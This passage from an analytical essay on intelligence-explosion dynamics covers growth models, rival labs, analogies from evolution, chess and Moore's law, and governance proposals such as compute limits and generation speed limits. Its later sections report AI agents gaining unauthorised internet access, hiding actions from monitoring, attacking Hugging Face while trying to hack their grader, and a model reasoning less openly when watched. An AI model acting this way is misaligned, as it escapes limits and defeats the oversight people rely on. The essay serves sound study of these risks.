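2. The growth rate of population is therefore 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology.
3. Technology grows at the rate g × p, so population grows at the rate g × p/(1−α).

Multiplying that rate by p gives

dp/dt = g × p² / (1−α)

This is the general growth equation with an exponent of 2. If the population starts at p₀, the solution is

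p = p₀ / (1 − g × p₀ × t/(1−α))

which goes to infinity at t = (1−α)/(g × p₀). With α = 0.5 and technology growing at first by 1 percent a year (g × p₀ = 0.01), that happens in year 50. The population doubles in the first 25 years, doubles again in the next 12.5, and so on. Income per person stays at subsistence the whole time. The assumption that keeps everybody poor is also the one that turns each invention into more inventors.

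The equation fits historical population growth surprisingly well. Around the year 1, world population was 170 million and growing by about 0.06 percent a year. In 1900 it was 1.6 billion and growing by 0.8 percent a year, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent. Across 37 periods going back a million years, Kremer found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The early population figures are rough estimates, but random errors in them would tend to hide such a pattern.

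Taken literally, that fit implies that world population, starting from its 1960 level, would become infinite in about 2023. The actual population in 2023 was a little over eight billion. In 1960, the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar extrapolation, presumably in jest according to Kremer, and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026.

Kremer's fuller model explains why the forecast failed. People can only have children so fast, so technology eventually grew faster than population, and incomes rose. At high incomes, people had fewer children, and population growth slowed.

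Neither brake obviously applies to AI. Copying a program takes minutes, and an owner has no reason to stop making copies while another would be profitable. Kremer assumed that population adjusts instantly only to simplify the mathematics, but the assumption describes software fairly well. The software loop is itself a Malthusian model, with chips in place of land.

Diminishing returns to research don't necessarily save us, either. Kremer also considered the more general equation for technology from Jones, in which ideas may get harder to find. Population then still grows faster than exponentially as long as

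r > 1 − α

where r is the returns parameter. Kremer put 1 − α at about a third, so an r of only 0.34 would have been enough for accelerating growth in a Malthusian world. The threshold is so low because doubling technology would eventually multiply the population by eight. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers. This corresponds to α = 0, and the threshold goes back to 1. So fixing the hardware does help, and Kremer's model gives some idea of how much, but whether it helps enough still depends on r.

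### Whether rivals can keep up

Hanson has argued against a sudden local takeoff by appealing to competition among copyable workers. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined dozens of groups racing to build the first affordable brain emulation. Groups would learn from each other's failures, and information would leak from the successful projects. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The winner might make trillions, but it wouldn't take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. The economy as a whole would then settle into a faster growth rate.

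Carl Shulman replied that copying makes it easier to form a cartel. A project could choose a few loyal experts, emulate them, and copy the emulations to get millions of workers who start out with the same aims. Hanson doubted that the copies would be loyal, since even twins fight.

Shulman also had an argument about research costs. He let s be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the project's hardware and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

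ds/dt = h × e(s)

Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, a project that gets ten times as much hardware immediately does research ten times as fast. Shulman thought a government could give the project its server farms. A private project might earn the money for hardware by selling games, books and music online, while keeping its software on its own premises.

Hanson answered with opportunity cost, the income a project gives up by using something itself. If an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100, using her in-house costs the project $100 an hour in lost rent, the same amount a rival would pay to hire her. This is sound economics if the project is willing to rent her out, but a rival can't hire an engineer the project keeps secret. Shulman thought secrecy would be profitable, because a project that sold its technology early would lose control of it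 and reduce its own profits.

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman worked out what happens when a project can buy some of what it needs but has to make the rest itself. Suppose an AI's capability is

I = S^a × H^b

where S is software that the project writes for itself and keeps, and H is hardware that it can buy. The AI divides its effort between improving S and earning money for H. Capability rises fastest if it spends a/(a+b) of its effort on software, so with a = b it works for money half the time. Growth is slower than exponential if a + b is below 1, exponential if it equals 1, and has a singularity if it is above 1.

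Taking part in the economy therefore doesn't prevent an explosion. An AI could spend half its time working for paying customers and still be on a path to a singularity. But trade does tie part of its progress to things that rivals can also buy.

Whether that keeps rivals level depends on the returns. Suppose two projects share nothing and both follow the growth equation with k = 1 per year, but one starts out twice as capable. After a year, the leader is 1.6 times as capable as the follower if the exponent p is 0.5, twice as capable if p is 1, and almost six times as capable if p is 1.5. In the last case, the ratio reaches nearly 1,800 after 1.4 years, even though the follower is only about seven months behind throughout.

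When growth is fast, a short lead in time can thus be a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every 16 years and secrets take three months to leak, the leader is about 1 percent ahead. If capability doubles every month, the same three months put it ahead by a factor of eight. Hanson's one-year lead would be a factor of about 4,000 in an economy that doubled every month. He was describing the time before the boom, and rivals would presumably catch up faster once they had fast workers too. But leaks keep projects level only if secrets leak in less time than capability takes to double.

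Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* lists factors that favour a singleton (a single agent that controls everything) and factors that favour many roughly equal projects. If selling a new algorithm is the most profitable way to use it, anyone with money can match the leader. Even a project that keeps its algorithms secret may find it most profitable to rent out its AI, which rivals could then use to build their own. Rivals can also catch up more easily than the leader can advance, because they know that a solution exists. But one project might make a discovery that speeds up all its later research, acquire a large sum of money, or hijack other people's computers. Any of these could give it a decisive lead, even if conditions usually favour many roughly equal projects.

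The leading laboratories today fall in between: they rent out their models to almost anyone, but use their newest ones internally before release. Anthropic also withheld parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors. The chips are for sale, but in limited numbers. It is hard to infer from this whether rivals would stay level during a rapid takeoff, because a project that expected one would have a much stronger reason to stop renting and selling.

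### Many winners and a fast takeoff

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of a rise in AI capability that is both fast and local. Competition bears only on whether the rise is local. Even if Hanson is right that no project ever gets far ahead, ten equal laboratories could all go from human-level to far superhuman AI in the same month.

Sharing inventions keeps projects level, but it may also bring the takeoff forward. In Kremer's example, an isolated society with α = 0.5 and g × p₀ = 1 percent a year reaches infinity in year 50. If five such societies share every invention from the start, each benefits from five times as many inventors, and they all reach infinity together in year 10. Real laboratories would gain less, because they often duplicate each other's work and sharing would prevent only some of that duplication. But the effect still runs against the hope that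 open competition will slow the takeoff.

A gradual, evenly spread rise of AI could also end badly for humans. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* supposes that Hanson is right that growth would be peaceful and shared, and points out that keeping people alive would still become a less and less profitable use of resources.

Hanson answers that people could live on what they own if property rights hold. In the same essay, he doubts that these rights would hold for long, and notes that farming peoples took land from nomads by force.

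Competition could slow a takeoff in a way that these models leave out. In the models, many small teams can do research as well as one large team, but training a leading AI system requires a very large run. If ten laboratories split a fixed stock of chips equally, each can do a run at most a tenth as large as a single owner could. Even if they shared every idea, they could not test the ones that work only at full scale unless they also pooled their chips.

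## Analogies from evolution, chess and technology

Besides population history, writers on the intelligence explosion draw on other long records of improvement, such as those of the human brain's evolution, chess programs, industrial research and human culture. Each record shows how something responded to efforts to improve it. To apply one to a class of AI designs, we need to know which parts of the process stayed fixed.

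### The growth of the human brain

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that the fossil record shows good returns on effort to improve minds. If the returns had diminished sharply, each later improvement should have taken evolution far longer. Instead, about 3.2 million years separate Australopithecus from Homo erectus, and only 1.8 million separate Homo erectus from modern humans. These steps may not have been equally large, so Yudkowsky also points to brain size, which grew at a steady or slightly rising rate.

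The brain's energy use, about a fifth of the body's supply, is further evidence. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking was worth little, later brains should have shrunk to save energy. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better "software" made extra "hardware" more valuable.

Selection for intelligence probably intensified once hominids competed mainly with their brains, and this could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 percent advantage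 has a 0.6 percent chance and takes 8,750 generations. If each improvement had become much less valuable, evolution would have nearly stopped. However, s measures reproductive advantage, and he concedes that a slight edge in intelligence might have increased reproduction far more than it improved problem-solving, for example if everyone wanted the cleverest mate.

There is also a selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes longer than that on average, the few who succeed will have spent similar times on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. Similarly, a very unlikely step in evolution would probably take up a large part of the history of a planet where intelligence did evolve. Yudkowsky concludes, from work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, that the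 time from Australopithecus to humans is too short to contain such a step.

Even if all this is right, it doesn't imply an explosion. Natural selection improved brains from outside, and intelligence rose roughly in proportion to the accumulated selection. If an AI does the improving, the effort put into improvement rises with its intelligence, and Yudkowsky concludes that it should "go FOOM". But proportional returns give only exponential growth (p = 1), and he accepts that stronger selection could explain all the apparent acceleration in brain size. Exponential growth could still be fast, since a programmer can design hundreds of interacting parts in a day. We can't infer from fossils how fast it would be, or whether the gains would get harder for an engineer.

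Sceptics offer another explanation for why a modest change in the brain had such large effects. Chimpanzees already had excellent vision, movement and social reasoning and lacked only symbolic thought, so adding it completed an otherwise highly developed system. In other areas, such as computer memory, Go programs and rockets, each comparable gain takes about a doubling of input. On this view, a jump like the human one could happen again only in an otherwise advanced system with a large gap in its abilities, and engineers rarely leave such gaps because they copy each other's solutions.

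That was a fair description of AI in 2010, but the abilities of today's systems are more uneven. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects and failed mainly on judgement. If judgement is the missing ability, adding it could cause a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this a "missing gears" situation and gives brain emulation as a likely example, since an emulation that is 99 percent finished may be almost useless. Such a jump wouldn't require self-improvement, so AI ability could still rise suddenly even if the sceptical reading of human evolution is right.

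Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already crossed all the big thresholds. Language let people accumulate knowledge, but they still can't copy a skill from one brain to another, as programs can. He is right that humans lack some abilities, though nobody knows how much each would add.

The hominid record refutes the claim that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, which is one argument against an explosion. Brains grew only fourfold, and most of the difference between people and chimpanzees is probably in how the brain works. A proof that AI on fixed hardware is non-explosive will need a different argument.

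### Chess ratings

On the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue for much slower growth. The ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. Suppose that designing machines is similar, so that a machine's ability to design others rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Leaving out a constant,

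dI/dt = log I

and after a long time T, intelligence is roughly T log T. Between T = 100 and T = 200, that rises from about 460 to about 1,060, or 2.3 times, while growth in a straight line would double. Felten doesn't claim to know that designing machines is like chess. He finds it plausible from his work on computational complexity, and thinks that people who expect an explosion have to explain why it isn't.

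The line is straight largely because Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above another is expected to score 64 percent against them, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year for thirty years improves its odds against an unchanged opponent more than 5,000-fold. In a later Princeton CITP post, Felten accepts that the same record would look exponential on another scale, but he prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate about AI. He therefore didn't pick the scale to suit his argument, but the officials chose it to rate chess players, and we can't infer from their choice how much research a machine can do for each point it gains.

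That is the number we need. Suppose an AI gains 50 points on some test each time cumulative research doubles, which is a logarithmic return like the one in chess. The outcome depends on how many points it takes to double the AI's research effort:

| Points needed to double research effort | Exponent p for cumulative research | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | Rises ever more slowly |
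| 50 | 1 | Rises at a steady pace |
| 25 | 2 | Goes to infinity at a finite date |

Felten assumes that research effort rises only in proportion to the score, which is slower than any of these. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find the threshold for real AI systems and calculated it as 15 percent per point.

The same problem affects a broader survey that Thorstad cites. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He is right that computing power is a poor measure of intelligence. But a linear gain in forecasting could be worth a little or a lot to a researcher,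 and we can't tell which from the survey's results.

Chess performance also has a ceiling. Felten's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018) reports Ken Regan's estimate, based on the error rates of the best programs, that perfect play would rate around 3600. The best programs then rated about 3400 to 3500, so Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years. A program rated 3500 would score about 36 percent against a perfect player. Regan could make this estimate because the rules of chess never change. Nobody can estimate the error rate of AI research in the same way, because we don't know what perfect research would look like.

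Yudkowsky notes that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer plays better than a ten-year-old program on a modern one, so better software brought large gains without new chips. But people wrote that software, so the chess record doesn't show what happens when a program on fixed hardware improves its own designer.

### Falling research productivity

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

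Thorstad's main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace by doing about eighteen times as much research. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He grants that AI would master a growing stock of knowledge more easily than people do.

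But these figures are surprisingly favourable to an explosion. Over 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. That makes the returns parameter r for chips about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If research effort grew at a steady rate, each doubling of transistor counts took only about 14 percent more research than the last.

We can apply this to Solomonoff's example, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes 1.14 years instead of one, because it needs 14 percent more work at twice the speed. The one after that takes about eight months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes less than five years. As Thorstad warns, even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds, but in this example the supply of research doubles in every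 round, which more than offsets the decline.

The example assumes that chips with twice as many transistors run AI twice as fast and that nobody has to wait for a factory, so it isn't a forecast. Estimates of r are also much closer to 1 for AI software than for chips, so chips may be an unusually favourable case. Still, Yudkowsky suggests a useful test. Anyone who draws a difficulty curve steep enough to stop AI from speeding up chip design should check whether it would also have stopped human engineers from keeping Moore's law going.

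During those decades, faster chips did not make the engineers' brains faster. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* puts the total gain from fifty years of Moore's law at about ten-billion-fold. That growth was roughly exponential, as we might expect when more and more people do the research with the same kind of brain.

Thorstad has a better argument from physics. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Even if engineers could shrink each transistor to the width of a single atom, the same flat area would hold only about a hundred times as many, which is fewer than seven further doublings. This bounds a restricted class of designs, flat chips made of transistors, however clever the designer is. It doesn't bound computing in general, because a designer could avoid it by stacking transistors in layers or using a different kind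 of device.

Science as a whole gives the sceptics stronger evidence than chips do. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, reports in *The Singularity is not coming* that the number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew roughly tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. He thinks that science nevertheless advanced at a steady pace, and that physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. This is a judgement, since scientific progress has no agreed unit, but Yudkowsky broadly shares it for recent history.

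They disagree about the cause. Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people organise science, and thinks extra scientists add little because groups of people combine their efforts badly. In one of his examples, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated online with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky expects faster minds to help more than extra ones, and better-designed minds to help most of all. If he's right, AIs that can copy themselves but can't speed up or redesign themselves would improve much more slowly than AIs without that restriction. But his explanation is convenient for his view, and a thousand AIs working together might have coordination problems too.

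### Minds and their surroundings

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because a mind can do little apart from its body, tools and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without other people don't learn to speak. The most intelligent people alive don't have exceptional power over the world to match. It takes a whole civilisation to build AI, so he expects a single AI to be no more able to build a better one than a single person is. He adds that feedback loops are common and don't explode. An empire can use conquered land to raise armies and conquer more, but rivals and other limits eventually stop it.

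In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that much of Chollet's argument applies to chimpanzees too. They also depend on their surroundings, and that didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable. He also argues that we can't infer much about machines from the limits of the cleverest people, because all human brains have nearly the same design, size and speed.

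Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that it must need a lot. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The general rule puts the chance of heads at 50 percent before any tosses, 83 percent after four heads in a row, and 67 percent after 150 heads and 75 tails. On a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, a program that always predicts 73 percent will do better at first, but after a couple of hundred tosses the general rule does about as well. The general rule can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, on which the specialised program would do very badly.

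Yudkowsky's most striking example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch and passed all human players in three days. But Go is an easy case for his argument, because the program can generate all the experience it needs from the rules. Testing a new training method requires a training run, which takes far more resources than a game of Go. Chollet's argument seems much stronger as a claim about the resources needed to gain experience than as a proof that a rapid intelligence explosion is impossible.

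Language models are partial evidence for both men's views. They learned from text that a civilisation took centuries to write, as Chollet would expect. But every copy of a trained model starts with what the original learned, which removes one of the main delays in human culture, the need to teach each child.

Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be fifty times faster. He gives no calculation, but even a much smaller speedup could be enough for a fast takeoff.

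### Choosing what to compare AI with

People who prefer analogies to detailed models often appeal to the "outside view", which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases. This works well for ordinary plans, such as predicting when you will finish your Christmas shopping from when you finished last year. But for AI, people disagree about which cases are similar. Hanson compares it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law. Another writer compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

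Yudkowsky objects to all of these analogies on the grounds that a trend can depend on conditions that nobody notices until they change. He borrows this point from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank began accepting more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, the steady pace of Moore's law depended on engineers who thought at human speed. If they thought a million times faster, they could do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, and it would be strange if the next chip still took two years. Yudkowsky accepts that detailed causal models can go wrong too, especially when there is little data to test them.

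We can make the choice less arbitrary by asking what each process left unchanged:

| Record | What drove the improvement | What stayed the same | AI designs it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Natural selection | The way selection works | Systems that a fixed outside process improves |
| Chess programs | Programmers and chip makers | The rules of the game | Systems with one closed task |
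| Moore's law | Engineers and their tools | The engineers' brains | Tools that help people do research |
| Human culture | People sharing knowledge | Brains, and the slowness of speech and schooling | Systems that can't copy or alter their own minds |

In evolution, chess and technology, the improver could not redesign its own mind, so these records are most informative about AIs that can't do so either. Even for those AIs, the records don't prove a limit on how fast they could improve. The chess record, for example, covers only the programs that people happened to write.

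A process can also level off many times and then stop levelling off. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction by pulling a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened. Before the last pull, Fermi said that this time it would keep climbing. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, so it must have grown about 16,000-fold. Anyone who had seen only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Fermi could predict the change because he understood how uranium and neutrons behave and had calculated how large the pile had to be.

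## Designs outside the class, and whether developers would avoid them

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks evidence from language models is little help in predicting whether a fast takeoff will happen. He argued in 2025 that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find a different, more brain-like learning method that gets there suddenly. If he is right, even a perfect proof about language models would fail the coverage condition.

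### A learning method that nobody has found

Byrnes takes the human cortex as proof that such a method exists. In his view, the cortex is one fairly uniform algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. The genome specifies the brain and the rest of the body with only about 25,000 genes, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. People with that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

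He guesses that training a brain-like system would take a thousandth of the computing used to train the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be at most about 30 person-years of research away. He reads the AI 2027 scenario as allowing millions of person-years for the same gap. He allows up to two calendar years for it, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could close it.

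He expects the last stretch to be short because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models mostly imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, keeps them close to what people already know. A brain-like system would lack that head start and would resemble AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that. Until the new method overtook language models, it would attract little money or attention, so most people would have no warning.

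The takeoff Byrnes describes involves almost no recursive self-improvement. Thirty human researchers could do 30 person-years of work in a year. So even a proof that self-improvement always fades would not rule out this takeoff, because people could produce it through ordinary research.

Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he also challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name one.

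### What his readers replied

One reader pointed out that several architectures, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer (the design behind most language models) without substantially beating it. This suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. If so, a limit found for transformers might hold for many other designs. Another reader answered that the limit could arise because these architectures are all neural networks that learn to predict text, so we can't infer much from them about systems that learn differently.

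Byrnes thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level system. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one number in a network and takes up one byte, storing them would take the memory of about 3,000 top gaming cards, though the reader admitted that this comparison is very rough.

Byrnes's argument holds even if he is wrong about the gaming card. A commenter estimated that a lifetime of human learning takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, and that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, the 10^24 operations that Davidson and colleagues assume would cost about $670,000. Thousands of organisations could afford that if they knew what to run.

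One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes replies that inventors could have put wheels on suitcases many years before they did, though he concedes that such cases are rare. He expects the new method in "probably 5 to 25 years". The commenter who estimated the cost of the computing thought cheap hardware alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance that the method arrives within ten years above about 25 percent.

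Another reader distinguished two claims in the essay. The reader found it fairly uncontroversial that AI is still far from the limits of efficient learning, but the claim that a small group will reach the frontier suddenly seemed to them to rest only on Byrnes's intuition. I think this is right. The brain is good evidence that an efficient method exists, but not that engineers will get from a poor version of it to a good one in a year or two. Still, a proof that rules out a fast takeoff has to cover a sudden jump, and the lack of strong evidence for one is not evidence against it.

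### Crossing the border without a new design

A non-explosive AI can help people find an explosive one. Byrnes expects language models to contribute no more than earlier research tools did, but even a contribution of that size could matter. If researchers would need 20 years to find an explosive design by themselves, tools that double their speed would cut that to ten. This could happen even if the tools never improved, so a limit on their self-improvement would not prevent it.

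A system can also leave the class when its owner runs more copies of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies together made AI research only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Copying doesn't change the AI's design, and an owner with enough chips could start the other 9,999 copies in an afternoon.

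Access to tools and networks can change just as easily. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That error would have removed the model from a class of AIs that can't reach the internet. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

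Groups of agents may also do things their developers didn't ask for. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), discusses a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had nothing to do with their task, and the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. This was not self-improvement, but it suggests that agents might evade a restriction if they could gain by doing so.

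A definition of the class therefore has to cover the number of copies, the chips they run on and their permissions, as well as the design. An inspector would have to check again whenever any of these changed.

### Services instead of an agent

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building a self-improving agent. Developers would provide AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and time to finish. One might translate a document and another design a circuit. Improving AI would also be a set of such tasks. One system would suggest a training method, another would test it, and people would decide what to build with the result.

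Drexler's services clearly meet the usefulness condition. One can also tell fairly easily whether a single service belongs to the class, since its operator sets the budget and deadline. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would probably qualify.

But limiting each service doesn't limit what the whole collection can do. If some services develop better services, the collection contains the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, spread over many programs. Drexler accepted that AI technology could improve recursively in this way, but argued that this didn't require a single agent with its own goals. That may well be safer, since people could inspect the work between one service and the next. It is slower only if they do, and because each inspection takes time, a competitor might skip it.

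### What an inspector could check

Rules for staying in the class are only useful if somebody can tell when a developer breaks them. The candidates differ a good deal in this respect:

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What can get past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Chips, power use and the length of the run | Better algorithms, and methods that need few chips |
| No fully autonomous AI research | Records of who directed each project | Research that AI does almost entirely, under a nominal supervisor |
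| Human approval of each generation | Whether somebody approved it | Approval by somebody who didn't understand the system |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | The dates of training and first use | A series of updates too small to count as new models |
| Capability thresholds | Test results | Abilities that the tests don't bring out |

Computing is the easiest of these to measure. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips and 100 days, and an inspector with access to the large data centres would be very unlikely to miss it. Byrnes's brain-like system, at 2 × 10^22 operations, would take ten chips about two months. A limit low enough to prevent that would apply to many university laboratories.

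A fixed limit on computing also weakens as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, the same number of operations achieves 27 times as much after three years. One of Byrnes's readers thought such limits might lead to a new method sooner, because laboratories that couldn't train bigger models would have to look for better ideas.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would block the training or deployment of a model that passes a threshold without equivalent improvements in safety, but that he proposes no values for the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version in which developers would have to show that the model has specific safety properties before taking it further.

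This sounds better than counting chips, because people are worried about capability, but it requires trustworthy tests. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's model Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. A system that keeps learning after its test, as Byrnes expects brain-like AI to do, could also learn to do a task that it had failed.

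A ban on fully autonomous research would still allow research that is mostly automated. By Amdahl's law, if people keep a tenth of the work, research can still go almost ten times as fast as before, which is the speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. The ban would have to set a minimum share of human work, and companies would have a strong incentive to overstate how much their people do.

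Requiring a person's approval could slow AI research more reliably, because a cleverer AI can't shorten the time it takes. Luuk tested this in his simulation of agents that search for useful hypotheses. When tests were quick, an agent that deliberately chose the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time finished 8.6 times as fast as one that did so 10 percent of the time. When a tenth of the useful steps also needed authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The simulated agents couldn't bypass authorisation, though, and the real agents in July looked for ways to bypass their grader.

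### A speed limit on generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that include a "speed limit" on self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations in a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability could grow by a factor of 67 million in a year with the shorter wait and 16 with the longer one, so only the longer wait does much to prevent a fast takeoff.

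At the moment, a 14-day wait would have little effect. If a generation takes about three months, the wait makes it only about 15 percent longer. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If only six more generations separate a takeoff in progress from dangerous capability, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks and six 90-day waits almost a year and a half.

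He is right that 14 days is far too short to study a new model properly. The wait would matter more if generation times fell to days, because it would then make up most of the time between models. But the rule would have little effect, however long the wait, if a company improved a model through many small updates or described capability research as safety research.

### Evaluators inside the company

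Most of these rules depend on records that only the company holds. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. In his September essay he calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.

The first results are mixed. METR's assessment of Anthropic is far more informative than anything the company had published about its own acceleration. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found. Zvi also worries that a company could meet a legal duty to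 assess risks with a document written just for that purpose. He says Anthropic has already written one framework for California's law alongside the policy it really uses.

Evaluators would be most useful for enforcing rules on a handful of companies with huge data centres. They would be no use against a small group with ten chips, because they can't check a laboratory that nobody knows about.

### Self-improvement research in the open

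Some researchers are openly trying to build systems outside the class. The magazine Foom reported on plans for an April 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. The organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the event "unconscionable" and said the organisers were treating the subject like an arcane mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's contact, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer. He said self-improvement was still at an early stage and the organisers wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

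Zhuge's description fits the systems that researchers had built by then, which mostly rewrote the code around a frozen model. Krueger worries about where the research leads. If Byrnes is right that there would be little warning, "early" is not very reassuring, because a dangerous method might look early until shortly before it worked.

Publication also makes rules for particular companies less effective, because anyone can use a published method, including developers who never agreed to any restriction. Byrnes thinks governments have no realistic prospect of regulating people who experiment with small models and post the results online. He adds that many people looking for a successor to language models sincerely describe their work as good for safety, because they expect the new systems to be easier to control.

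### Pauses and promises in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

By July, many people inside the industry wanted more restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to stop. In Daniel Eth's reading of the letter, quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a pause means stepping on the brake, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless you can turn it off.

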